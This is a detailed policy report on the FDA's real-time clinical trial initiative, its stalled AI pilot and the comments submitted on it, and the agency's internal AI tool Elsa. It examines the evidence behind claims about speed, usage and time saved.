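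Joining Phase 2 and Phase 3 leaves a company less time to study its Phase 2 results, and executives in the Tufts interviews complained that companies already make too little use of those results when choosing doses and endpoints for Phase 3. A company that moves straight into a large trial with the wrong dose may lose more time than it saved. A company that joins the phases also has to pay for the Phase 3 drug supply before it knows whether Phase 2 will succeed.

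### The precedent in cancer drug reviews

In 2018, the FDA started Real-Time Oncology Review, which lets the agency begin reviewing a cancer drug application before it is complete. The company submits the main results of its pivotal trial soon after they are ready and adds the other parts as it finishes them.

The first approval under the programme came in July 2018, for wider use of the breast cancer drug ribociclib, less than a month after the formal submission. Reviews usually take 10 to 12 months, but the difference overstates how much time the programme saved. Reviewers had started work before the submission, so the official review time left out part of the review. The FDA also already knew ribociclib, which was on the market. And the agency selects applications with clear results and simple trial designs, which it could probably have reviewed faster anyway.

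A more basic difference from the 2026 trials is that Real-Time Oncology Review begins after the pivotal trial has produced its main results, so it can shorten only the last stage of development. AstraZeneca and Amgen are sending signals from earlier-stage trials, years before a possible application for these uses.

The FDA has since extended early submission beyond cancer. Officials explained on another FDA podcast that Makary's priority voucher programme lets a company submit most of its application before the final results arrive. BioSpace reports that a voucher could cut the review to one or two months. Makary said on a further FDA podcast that most of an application has nothing to do with the pivotal trial's results, so reviewers can read it while the trial is still running. Much of the time saved therefore comes from sending documents early, which requires no live feed from patients'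 records.

### Competition with China

Makary had linked continuous trials to China since at least the October interview, when he said the FDA had to become more competitive in how it handles applications and early trials. Officials repeated the argument in April. According to HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer*, China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials passed that of the United States in 2021, and in 2024 China registered more than 7,100 trials, 39% of the global total. Schiller testified to the Senate health committee that the number of novel drugs in development by Chinese companies had nearly doubled between 2021 and 2024, to almost 4,400.

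The IQVIA Institute found, however, that companies based in China started fewer trials in 2025 than the year before, while those based in the United States started more.

China's main advantage also comes before a trial has any results to send. In BioCentury's *Parkinson's deep dive & FDA trial reforms*, Steve Usdin, the biotech news service's Washington editor, compared the timelines. If every HHS reform works as planned, launching a Phase 1 trial in the United States will take about 15 months. That is less than half the current time but still about seven months longer than in China, where animal studies, ethics review and regulatory review happen at the same time. Overlapping them is faster but riskier, because a problem in one can make the work on the others useless. China also enrols patients faster once a trial has started.

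HHS describes similar obstacles in the United States. The National Cancer Institute recommends opening a trial at a hospital within 90 days, but some data show it takes well over 160. Companies take an average of 380 days from requesting an FDA meeting about a first human trial to applying to start it. In February, Makary blamed hospital contracts, ethics reviews and the application process, according to PharmTech (2026). Real-time reporting does not speed up any of these steps.

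Companies cause some of the delay themselves. HHS cites a study in which 45% of changes to trial protocols were at least partly avoidable (a different figure from Makary's 45%). Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the AI trial company QuantHealth, said that faster regulation does not necessarily lead to scientific success and that sponsors often fall short on trial design (Bilodeau, 2026, *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*).

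### Why it is too early to measure a saving

Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania told Schell in June that it was "still too early to say" whether the new method made trials more efficient. Setting up the system takes time, and both the sponsor and the hospital have to train their staff. In AstraZeneca's trial, for example, the hospital had to link its health record to the Clinical Pipe connector, according to the FDA's podcast. The first trials at a hospital could therefore take more work than ordinary ones, even if later trials take less.

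A shortage of FDA reviewers could also cause delays. If a signal arrives in three days but then waits two months for a reviewer, the patient gains little from the faster delivery. Woodcock told Potter that there are thousands of trials and only some hundreds of reviewers, who do not have time for another layer of monitoring. Woodcock expects real-time reporting to be "an extremely modest tool" for special circumstances.

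Investment analysts at Jefferies expected the initiative to shorten development times, while those at Evercore ISI called it a logical next step "rather than a major step-change", in comments that HHS reprinted. Makary said on the podcast that real-time trials were "not the silver bullet" and presented them as a step towards continuous trials.

The choice of trials may also limit the savings. Walsh wanted the wider pilot to concentrate on Phase 1 and early Phase 2 trials. But drug companies that commented on the pilot saw less value in real-time reporting for small, closely monitored first-in-human studies, according to *The Sponsor Consensus*, a summary by Paradigm Health, which sells the technology. Continuous review is already normal in these studies, so a real-time feed may save little time.

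The FDA could measure the time saved directly in the two current trials, since it is also collecting their data in the usual way. For each decision, the agency could record the dates on which the real-time signals and the conventional data each became sufficient. If both led to the same decision, the difference between the dates would be the most time the feed could have saved.

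## The wider pilot: what the FDA asked, what it was told and what followed

The FDA planned a wider pilot to learn how real-time reporting would work for other drugs, companies and hospitals, which two cancer trials with one technology supplier can't show. In April it promised to choose the participants by August, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had chosen any.

### What the FDA asked

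The FDA published its request for comments, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), on 29 April in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. The pilot would recruit sponsors running or planning early-phase trials. It would cover products under the FDA's centres for drugs and for biologics (such as vaccines and cell therapies) and its Oncology Center of Excellence. The FDA did not offer places to contract research organisations, technology companies or hospitals in their own right, but it asked which partnerships with sponsors would work best.

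The FDA listed eight things AI might do in these trials. It could help recruit patients, raise doses, monitor safety and run adaptive designs, which change a trial according to its early results. It could also support earlier decisions to move from Phase 1 to Phase 2, and help validate endpoints. Finally, it might better assess biomarkers, which are measurable signs such as the level of a protein in the blood, or use them to select patients.

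The agency used the definition of AI in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. A language model that reads doctors' notes would probably count, and so might a statistical model that suggests the next dose.

Most of the notice consists of questions, 38 in all. Sixteen are about the design of the pilot, including which trials to include, how to select sponsors, how long the pilot should last and how companies could share lessons without giving away secrets. The other 22 are about how to tell whether it had worked. For example, the FDA asked how to measure:

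- the time between the end of Phase 1 and the start of Phase 2
- how often decisions made with AI agree with decisions made the usual way
- how quickly a trial detects a safety signal and responds to it
- whether an AI model gets worse over time, or works less well for some groups of patients

The FDA also asked what to compare the results with, such as past trials, current trials without AI, or simulations. It had therefore announced a summer launch before deciding what the pilot would test or what would count as success.

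### Real-time data or AI?

The notice does not use the phrase "real-time", although the FDA's press release the day before had described the same request as being about "a proposed pilot program for RTCT". When the FDA (2026) later extended the comment deadline, it asked people to put "RTCT-Response to RFI" in the subject line of their emails. The agency evidently had a single pilot in mind, but a company that read only the notice would not have learned that the pilot might involve sending data to the FDA during a trial.

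AI and real-time reporting can each work without the other. For example, a company can use AI to find eligible patients without sending the FDA any data early, and a live feed can report fevers without AI. A pilot of AI for finding patients would need recruitment data, while a pilot of real-time reporting would need agreed signals, connections to hospital records and reviewers with time to look at the results.

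The FDA's example of a decision it hoped to improve was whether to let a Phase 1 study proceed. A live feed of trial results is unlikely to help with this, because the agency normally decides during its 30-day review of the application, before anyone in the trial has taken the drug. AI could still help at that point, for instance by predicting a safe starting dose from animal data.

Almost 240 organisations and individuals had commented by 1 July (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*). The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), which represents biotech companies, wrote that it could not tell whether the main aim was real-time data or wider use of AI. It suggested treating the two separately, since AI is only one way to share data in real time and has many other uses in trials. BIO also asked what "real-time" meant, and whether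 the FDA wanted raw hospital records, uncleaned trial data or data the sponsor had already checked. PhRMA, the trade group for large drug companies, also wanted the agency to explain how real-time trials fitted into the pilot, and to consult on them separately.

The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy asked what regulatory gap the pilot would close. For AI, the gap is uncertainty about how the FDA will treat the results, not a lack of access. ACRO, the contract research organisations' trade group, wrote that its members already use AI at every step of a trial. BIO asked, for example, whether a sponsor has to amend the protocol if an AI model recommends a different dose, and whether the consent form should tell patients that the trial uses AI. A pilot could have produced answers to these questions even if it never sent a signal early.

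The gap is easier to identify for real-time reporting, because the rules on expedited reports leave out tumour responses and familiar side effects. The FDA would still have to show that seeing these sooner leads to better decisions. Duke-Margolis cautioned that not every decision benefits from speed.

### Who should take part

ACRO wanted the FDA to admit contract research organisations to the pilot directly, "not as subcontractors visible only through a sponsor relationship". It pointed out that small, emerging drug companies started 68% of trials in 2025. These companies often get their AI tools through contractors, so ACRO argued that a pilot open only to sponsors would under-represent them.

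That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a small company could join as a sponsor and bring its contractor along. ACRO's better argument is that a contractor runs trials for many sponsors and can test one AI tool across all of them. If the tool works in one company's trial and fails in another's, the contractor can look for the reason. ACRO's members would also benefit, because joining an FDA pilot would help them sell their AI tools and influence the rules for using them.

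The Milken Institute, a nonprofit think tank, was more worried about hospitals. Its medical research arm, FasterCures, warned in *Request for Information on AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* that real-time trials could become a "high-speed lane" for sponsors and hospitals that already have the most resources. It recommended that the pilot include at least one site outside the academic medical centres, diseases other than cancer and rare conditions, and trials started by researchers as well as companies.

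The April trials make this worry reasonable. AstraZeneca and Amgen are two of the world's largest drug companies, and the only hospitals the FDA named, MD Anderson and the University of Pennsylvania's, are major research centres. Community sites often have to use more than a dozen unconnected systems, according to FasterCures, and many can't easily use their health records to find patients for a trial, so a feed that works at MD Anderson could fail at a community site.

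ACRO agreed that community sites matter but thought it might be better to begin with organisations that have good digital systems and add the others later. Starting with well-equipped hospitals would produce a working system sooner, but it would delay finding problems that might require a different design. Including one community hospital from the start, as FasterCures proposed, seems an easy way to find some of these problems early, though one hospital can't represent all the rest.

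FasterCures also questioned whether hospitals should send so much data. It cited research showing that about 30% of clinical trial procedures are not essential to the trials' main questions. Automating the transfer of all the resulting data would only make it easier to collect too much. FasterCures wanted the pilot to test whether AI could help companies decide what to leave out, which is close to Jeremy Walsh's aim of making decisions from less data.

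FasterCures recommended that participating trials use electronic consent forms that explain the real-time monitoring to patients. Only about 40% of studies used electronic consent in 2025. FasterCures also noted that few of the ethics boards that approve trials have much experience with AI or real-time safety monitoring, so smaller hospitals might have to wait longer for approval.

### Paradigm Health's interest

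Paradigm Health, the only company supplying the feed, announced its response on 30 June, the day after comments closed. Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA launches pilot for real time clinical trials* reported that every trial in the programme would use the company's platform. If that included the wider pilot, each new sponsor would have been a new user of Paradigm's product, so the company would have had a direct financial interest in how many trials the FDA admitted and what kind.

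Paradigm also has more experience with the feed than anyone else, so its comments are useful, but its commercial interest may affect how it summarises what others want. For example, it reported that sponsors saw less value in real-time reporting for small first-in-human studies. This is plausible, but larger trials would presumably also bring Paradigm more business.

To reduce the dependence on one supplier, FasterCures asked the FDA to publish an open data format, with exact specifications for how a system should send a signal. Any company could then build software that connects to the agency, and a hospital with its own system would not have to install Paradigm's. ACRO similarly wanted technology companies to be able to submit summaries directly to a secure FDA system.

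Amy Abernethy, a former FDA principal deputy commissioner who also contributed to a comment, told Potter that real-time trials were "an ecosystem challenge, not just a sponsor challenge". Health systems, technology suppliers and regulators would have to agree on common standards before the method could spread.

### How long the pilot should last

Duke-Margolis thought the planned length of three to six months was short for what the FDA hoped to learn. In its notice, the FDA gave no length and asked commenters to suggest one, so the figure must have come from elsewhere, possibly the agency's industry day on 15 May. The FDA suggested at an industry day that sponsors could save time by adapting existing projects, and Duke-Margolis asked for guidance on which parts of a project the agency considered suitable.

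A six-month pilot would almost certainly have had to adapt existing trials, because contracts and ethics review alone can take up to 13 months for a new trial. But a trial that is already running has its protocol, consent forms and data systems in place, and changing them takes time too. TRAVERSE had also finished enrolling, so it could no longer test whether AI improves recruitment or the choice of dose.

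ACRO proposed a programme of 18 to 36 months, with a first period of about 12 months. Companies would join at different times, and each would go through evaluations lasting three to six months. The plan would keep the FDA's short timescale for questions that participants can answer quickly, such as how long a signal takes to arrive and how often it is wrong. It would allow up to three years for questions that take longer, such as whether an AI model's performance declines.

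Even three years would be too short for one of the FDA's questions, which was how to measure whether better early decisions reduce failures in late-stage trials. A drug in Phase 1 today may not finish Phase 3 for most of a decade. The pilot would also be far too small. Suppose AI helped companies make better early decisions, and the share of drugs that succeed in Phase 3 rose from 30% to 40%. The number of drugs needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

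(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

A fair comparison would therefore take around 700 drugs that reach Phase 3, half of them developed with AI and half without.

ACRO advised the FDA not to rely on late-stage results, partly because many things besides early decisions affect them. It preferred measures that are directly observable in a pilot, such as whether dose choices are consistent and how many avoidable changes companies make to their protocols.

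### How to tell whether it worked

ACRO's most useful proposals aimed to stop participants from choosing flattering results afterwards. Each participant would pick one main use of AI and state in advance what it expected to achieve and how it would measure this. Reports would describe failures as well as successes. Without such rules, a company that tried AI in ten parts of a trial could report only the part that went well.

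ACRO also wanted to divide the response to a safety problem into five timed steps: the event, its entry in the record, its coding into a standard medical term, its review, and any action. The timings would show whether a feed that sped up entry in the record also led to earlier action. ACRO wanted the pilot to count missed signals and false alarms too, so that a fast but unreliable system would not be judged a success.

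ACRO suggested comparing AI and ordinary methods side by side at similar hospitals within the same study. This is better than comparing a new trial with an old one, because the disease, drug and protocol are the same. But the comparison isn't randomised, and hospitals that volunteer to use AI may be better organised than those that don't. Randomly choosing which hospitals use AI would solve that problem if enough hospitals took part.

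Duke-Margolis wanted all participants to report the same few measures, including the time between phases, the quality of decisions and the validity of the AI. This is compatible with ACRO's plan if each company reports the common measures alongside its own. If every company reported only what suited its project, the FDA would get separate case studies.

### What companies wanted in return

PhRMA was optimistic about the pilot but wanted to know how the FDA would protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A participating company would show the agency early results for an unapproved drug, and perhaps the workings of its own AI model. The FDA, meanwhile, wanted participants to share what they learned.

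Commenters disagreed about how much to publish. FasterCures wanted a public report on lessons learned to be a condition of taking part. ACRO preferred that participants report to the FDA, which would then publish combined findings without naming companies. Anonymous summaries would protect secrets better, but readers could not check whether a result came from one well-equipped hospital or from several ordinary ones. The FDA could reduce this problem by publishing the methods, the type of hospital and the error rates while leaving out the drug and the model's code.

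PhRMA also asked the FDA to assure sponsors that taking part would not delay or replace their normal meetings with the agency. Walsh had suggested that such meetings might become unnecessary, so the concern had some basis. If the FDA itself used AI in the pilot, PhRMA wanted the agency to meet the standards it expects of industry. BIO wanted the FDA to keep to its earlier statement that it would not need patient-level data. BIO also warned that unclear success criteria and AI models that nobody could explain might discourage companies from joining.

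All these organisations supported the general idea, and most of their requests were for details the FDA could have supplied in its selection criteria.

### The dates that passed

The FDA extended the comment period by 30 days after someone asked for more time. It gave no new dates for the later steps.

| Step | Original plan | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments close | 29 May | Closed on 29 June |
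| FDA publishes selection criteria | July | No public sign of them |
| FDA selects participants | August | No public sign of any |
| Pilot starts | Summer | No reported start |

The extension left the FDA at most about a month to read the comments and still publish criteria in July. Some delay would have been unsurprising, but coverage from the autumn gives no later dates. On 2 September, after both deadlines had passed, Potter described the proof of concept announced in April and mentioned no new participants. Two months later, *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, Schell's rundown of the year's federal trial initiatives, listed the April announcement and the request for comments but no later step. Schell added that nobody had yet shown whether real-time reporting would meaningfully shorten development.

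This is good evidence that the FDA did not launch the pilot publicly on schedule, but weaker evidence that it has abandoned the pilot. The agency may still be working on the criteria, or it may have approached companies privately, though selecting them that way would be hard to reconcile with its April promise to publish the criteria first. There is no sign that the FDA has formally cancelled the pilot.

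Contract research companies were nonetheless advising sponsors to prepare. Renita Hite of Novotech told Potter that before the first patient joins, a sponsor should decide which signals to share, who reviews them and how large a change requires action. Alicia Baker of Fortrea suggested rehearsing realistic scenarios to find out whether staff know who can make a decision and how to document it. This preparation could be useful in any trial that reports early. But a small company might not want to pay for it before it knows whether it can join a pilot or what the pilot would require.

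### Who runs the FDA and its AI work

Makary and Walsh, the two officials most closely associated with the project, left about two weeks after announcing it. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, also left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, a chief AI and regulatory strategy officer, told Bilodeau in July that it was "unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are" for the FDA's agency-wide AI work.

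Diamantas's statement did not commit the agency to this pilot. The FDA can prioritize AI by expanding the tools its own staff use, without asking any sponsor to change a trial.

The departures alone may not explain the missed dates, because neither Makary nor Walsh was formally in charge of the pilot. The FDA had assigned it to the deputy chief medical officer, Mallika Mundkur, and ACRO was still addressing its comments to Mundkur on 24 June. But Mundkur's post is in the Office of the Commissioner, and a change of leadership there can easily alter the office's priorities.

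In November, the White House withdrew President Trump's nomination of Heidi Overton as permanent commissioner, according to Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). Beach (2026), in *Kennedy appoints Sara Brenner to temporarily lead FDA*, reported that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced on 30 November that Sara Brenner would "soon" become acting commissioner for the second time. Diamantas had submitted a resignation effective on 4 December, according to Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. Whoever takes up the pilot next will therefore probably report to the third head of the agency since the pilot was announced. It is less clear who now leads the FDA's AI work.

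### Operation TrialBlazer and the autumn programmes

While the AI pilot stalled, the government started several other efforts to speed up trials. HHS announced its Operation TrialBlazer plan in June. The first measures listed on the FDA's page about the plan, *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), help companies prepare a Phase 1 trial and don't require AI or a live feed. They include a website that explains the application, a contact centre, and clearer advice on how much manufacturing data to submit. The FDA estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only the manufacturing data needed at that stage.

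TrialBlazer also includes the Expedited IND Pilot, in which research institutions help sponsors prepare applications for first-in-human trials. Sponsors can submit an application in parts, and the FDA hopes better applications will lead to fewer clinical holds. The agency proposed this pilot in June, about eight weeks after the AI pilot. By 15 September, the FDA (2026) had announced the final design and begun accepting applications.

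The FDA could therefore still take a pilot from proposal to launch in under three months, despite the changes in leadership. The Expedited IND Pilot had the advantages of a clear purpose and no need to connect hospital records to the agency. It might also relieve FDA reviewers of some work, because the June proposal had outside institutions helping to develop and review trial protocols, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*. A live feed, by contrast, would give reviewers more to watch. The FDA's June description also named contract research organisations as possible partners, which is close to what ACRO had requested for the AI pilot.

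HHS announced more programmes on 30 September. Jensen reports that the largest, Surpass, will run for five years and offer government money and support to teams with new ideas in three areas. Its stated vision is for drug development to work as "a continuous learning system rather than a sequence of disconnected trials". This is much like Makary's idea of continuous trials, but Surpass starts by funding proposals, whereas the April plan was to connect the FDA to trials companies were already running.

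On the same day, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research, started three projects. One aims to speed up enrolment, one to build a nationwide data infrastructure, and one to give patients in research more control. The data project could help the many community hospitals that, according to FasterCures, lack the systems for real-time reporting. The enrolment project targets a larger source of delay than slow reporting.

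These newer programmes have taken over several of the AI pilot's goals, but so far they appear to have bypassed the pilot itself, and there is no public evidence that any of them has formally absorbed it. A team funded by Surpass might propose to use AI or send results early. But in April the FDA had set out to learn whether its own reviewers could make good decisions sooner, and the project would not test that unless the agency agreed to review the results during the trial.

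## What Elsa does and how many FDA staff use it

While the wider pilot stalled, the FDA kept expanding Elsa, its AI tool for employees. Elsa started in June 2025 as a chatbot that answered questions about documents staff gave it. Eleven months later, the agency began connecting Elsa to FDA databases. Officials say that most of the workforce uses AI and that it saves a lot of time, but they have published little evidence for either claim.

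### How Elsa answers a question

An FDA employee types a question or an instruction into Elsa, and a large language model writes the reply. A privacy assessment published by HHS describes two kinds of chat. In the general chat, the model relies on what it learned in training and on any files the employee attaches. In the document library chat, the employee first builds a collection of files, which Elsa searches before it answers.

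Engineers call the second method retrieval-augmented generation. Chew and Yang (2026) write in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* that the consulting firm Deloitte built Elsa with this method, and that the tool evolved from CDER-GPT, an earlier tool at the FDA's drug centre.

Suppose a reviewer puts a company's study reports in a library and asks which patients had liver problems. In a typical system of this kind, software first divides the reports into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and gives them to the language model, which uses them to write an answer. A passage about raised transaminases, which are liver enzymes, can match even if it never mentions the liver. But if the search misses a relevant passage, the model answers without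 it.

The FDA says the models do not train on what staff enter or what companies submit, so a model can use a confidential report to answer a question without being changed by it. This partly answers the law firm Hogan Lovells, which had asked whether Elsa would have to "forget" one company's data before analysing another's application. But the files stay in the library, so confidentiality also depends on who can open them.

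Accounts differ on where Elsa first ran. Chew and Yang say the original version ran in Amazon's cloud for government customers, while Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, says Elsa ran in Google's cloud from the start. According to a separate HHS privacy assessment (2025), the FDA had adopted Google's cloud platform to support Elsa by late 2025, and by default Google could not see the agency's data there. The FDA now describes Elsa as built in Google's cloud under FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal security standard for cloud services.

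### What staff use it for, and what it may not do

When the FDA launched Elsa, it said the tool could help with tasks such as summarising side effect reports, comparing drug labels and writing code for databases. The agency was also using it to speed up reviews of trial protocols and identify high-priority inspection targets. Jeremy Walsh, then Chief AI Officer, told an industry meeting that June that staff used it to remove private details from side effect reports before publication, according to RAPS (2025).

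Everyday use seems to have been more modest. *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, an article by the Washington news site NOTUS, reports that Makary told CNN in July 2025 that most staff were using Elsa for its "organization abilities", including finding studies and summarising meetings. A poor summary of a meeting is usually a nuisance, but a summary of side effects that leaves out a death could change a reviewer's opinion of a drug. The number of people who use Elsa is therefore a poor measure of its influence on the FDA's decisions.

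Officials have consistently said that Elsa does not make those decisions. Makary said in Healthcare Brew's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary talks the ‘AI revolution’ at the agency* (2026) that AI was not deciding whether to approve or reject a drug. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026) reports that officials repeated this at a legal conference in May 2026 but would not rule out AI making such decisions in the future. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* that Steven Musser, a senior food official, told the same conference that inspectors would find it difficult to use AI during an inspection.

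AI can still influence people's decisions. Makary told the conference that AI was helping the FDA identify low-risk facilities for a trial of one-day inspections. If the software wrongly rates a factory as low-risk, inspectors may spend less time there, even though an official made the final choice.

### From Claude to Gemini

Elsa originally ran on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of them, citing concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The dispute was unrelated to Claude's performance at the FDA.

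HHS cut off its employees' direct access to Claude the following Monday, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. An FDA employee could still use Claude through Elsa just after the email arrived, but Google's Gemini would become Elsa's primary model, according to a notice on an internal website. The employee considered Claude by far the most useful tool for serious scientific work. The agency had spent a year training reviewers to write instructions for the model, and the employee feared the decision would "wipe out 18 months of efforts".

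Chew and Yang, who advise companies on legal and AI matters, argue that replacing Claude is complicated because developers had tuned Elsa's search system and standard instructions to it. They also warn that changing models mid-review could leave inconsistent analyses in the FDA's records, which could expose the decision to a legal challenge.

Their worry about a sudden move to another company's cloud was probably overstated, since Gemini was already available in Elsa and the FDA already had Google's platform. But no one has published a comparison of Elsa's answers before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether Elsa got better or worse.

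It is also unclear whether Elsa still offers Claude. Government Executive's *FDA to pilot real-time clinical drug trials through cloud and AI* (2026) reported in late April that the FDA used both companies' models. On 28 August, a federal judge ruled that the government's actions against Anthropic were unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The six-month phase-out that Trump had announced would have just ended by then. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that a week after the ruling, a Pentagon official said the company was still designated a supply chain risk. The FDA has not announced a return to Claude.

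### Agents, web search and Elsa 4.0

In December 2025, the FDA gave all employees access to agentic AI, systems that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks. For example, an agent might find every report of a particular side effect, put the cases in a table and draft a memo. The FDA suggested using agents to help with meetings, reviews and inspections, but did not require staff to use them.

The FDA also ran a two-month challenge for staff to build their own agents. Healthcare Brew's reporter heard Makary say in January that the agency had built 150 new AI systems. When asked about them in March, he said there had been 181 submissions and that the agency had not yet implemented any of them.

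Elsa 4.0 followed on 6 May 2026, after smaller improvements in versions 2.0 and 3.0. The FDA said staff could now create custom agents, generate documents, analyse numerical data and draw charts. The new version can also take dictation and convert scanned pages into searchable text, which should help with older files.

Elsa also gained web search, although RAPS reported that Walsh had doubted in June 2025 that it would ever get real-time internet access. He worried that a connected system with sensitive documents could accidentally share proprietary information.

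Elsa had no web access, however, so its general knowledge was out of date. In Elsa's first week, two senior officials told RAPS (2025) that it had identified Robert Califf as the current commissioner and Stacy Amin, who left in 2021, as chief counsel. One of them said its public data stopped in April 2024.

The FDA says Elsa 4.0 can use "refreshed secure web data" but "is not connected to the internet". Both statements could be true if Elsa searches a stored copy of web pages that another system updates, or if a separate service searches the web for it. A stored copy would be safer, because a live search sends at least the search terms outside the agency, and a search for an unapproved drug and "liver failure" could reveal a company's secret. The FDA has not said which method it uses. Elsa has more access to the web than it did in 2025, but it may not have the real-time access that Walsh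 doubted it would ever get.

### What HALO changes

In mid-2025, an FDA reviewer told NOTUS that Elsa had no access to agency files and was not integrated across the FDA's centres. Staff had to find and upload the documents they needed. HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), which the FDA announced with Elsa 4.0, combines more than 40 application and submission data sources, systems and portals in one platform. Once HALO is connected to Elsa, staff can query these data without uploading files to each chat.

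Athni gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant. The reviewer may need earlier submissions to the FDA, clearances for related devices, clinical trial results and reports of injuries after similar products went on sale. Reviewers used to have to search several systems for this information, but with HALO they could search it all at once.

It is unclear how much of HALO was searchable with Elsa in May, or is now. The FDA announced only that it had begun to integrate the two systems. Walsh said, "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data," but also said that Elsa would "soon" become the main way to access the FDA's data.

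Connecting the two also makes some mistakes harder to notice. A reviewer who uploads five reports knows which documents Elsa is using, but may not realise that Elsa has missed an important page when it chooses from millions. Athni warns that errors in finding or combining data could spread through a review, and that correcting them could use up some of the time saved.

It is also unclear who can see which data. Sridhar Mantha, then acting chief information officer, told the May conference that HALO's data were "compartmentalized and segmented by center". This should limit who can see a company's files, but could also prevent a drug reviewer from finding something useful in the device centre's records. The FDA had promised in Elsa's privacy assessment to update its assessments before making certain connections to other systems.

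HALO could in principle store the signals from TRAVERSE and STREAM-SCLC as well, but there is no public evidence that it does.

No public announcement of a version after Elsa 4.0 is easy to find. In September 2026, the FDA named a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*, giving this work a senior leader again after Walsh's departure. Under an executive order, the FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence" on a web page it updated in November, but the new name does not mean that Elsa has new abilities.

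### Where the 80% figure comes from

The claim that more than 80% of FDA staff use Elsa probably goes back to a talk Walsh gave at Google's Cloud Next conference in Las Vegas in April 2026. Government Executive reported that about 1% of the workforce had regularly used generative AI in early 2025, and that the "adoption rate" was now above 80%, with some centres above 90%. Walsh was talking about generative AI in general, and the article's next sentence mentioned Elsa as one of the agency's most popular tools.

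Other articles mentioned the 80% figure close to Elsa. The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* gave the figure and then described Elsa. Nextgov's *FDA launches updated AI and consolidated data platform*, which is about Elsa 4.0, repeated it at the end. Neither article stated that 80% of staff used Elsa, but a reader could easily get that impression.

The number of FDA employees who use generative AI may be much larger than the number who use Elsa, because they have other AI tools. An HHS spokesperson confirmed in March that staff could still use ChatGPT and Gemini for authorised work, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*.

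| Date | Who gave the figure | Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Walsh | About 6,000 people | Elsa users | An average week |
| December 2025 | The FDA | More than 70% of staff | Elsa users | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Walsh | More than 80% of staff | Adoption of generative AI | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. | More than 90% of reviewers | Users of AI tools | Not stated |

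The best figure for Elsa itself is therefore the 70% from December, which the FDA attributed to unpublished internal data. It could mean that 70% of staff used Elsa every week or had tried it at least once. Walsh's 80% is also unclear. The word "regularly" applied to the 1% at the start, but the 80% referred to "adoption", which could mean anything from logging in once to using AI every day.

Only the first figure has a clear time period. *The agentic era* (Dahut, 2026) puts the FDA's workforce at 18,000. Dahut runs Google's public sector business, which supplies the agency. Of that workforce, 6,000 weekly users would be about 33%, 70% would be 12,600 people, and 80% would be 14,400. Elsa may well have become more popular, since it was only a few weeks old in June 2025 and the FDA has improved it since. But some of the apparent growth could come from comparing weekly users with people who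 have ever used it.

According to an HHS assessment of a related Google system, both employees and direct contractors use Elsa. If the FDA counted contractors as users but divided by the number of employees, its usage percentages would be too high. The agency could settle most of these questions by publishing how many people use Elsa each week and how many of them are reviewers.

### How much time it saves

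On the day Elsa launched, Makary quoted a scientific reviewer who said a job that used to take two to three days now took six minutes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule*). Makary did not say what the job was, or whether the six minutes included checking the result. Other FDA employees told the news outlet STAT that the launch was rushed and that the agency was "over-inflating" what Elsa could do.

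Walsh gave a similar example in April 2026, when he said that AI had cut some administrative tasks from 10 days to 20 minutes in early pilots. Extreme cases like these show what is possible, but not how much time AI saves on the average task.

The broadest measurement comes from Makary, who told Healthcare Brew in March that the agency's AI tools had saved 17,000 hours of work. The magazine's editors added for context that the FDA has more than 14,000 staff. Makary said the agency had measured this since it introduced the tools, but did not explain how or over how many months.

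The total saving is only about 1.2 hours per person, or about two minutes a week if it covers the whole period from the end of June 2025 to early March 2026. Only about 700 to 1,100 tasks like the one Makary described at launch would save the same amount of time, so either savings that large are rare or the FDA counted only a small part of what its staff do with AI.

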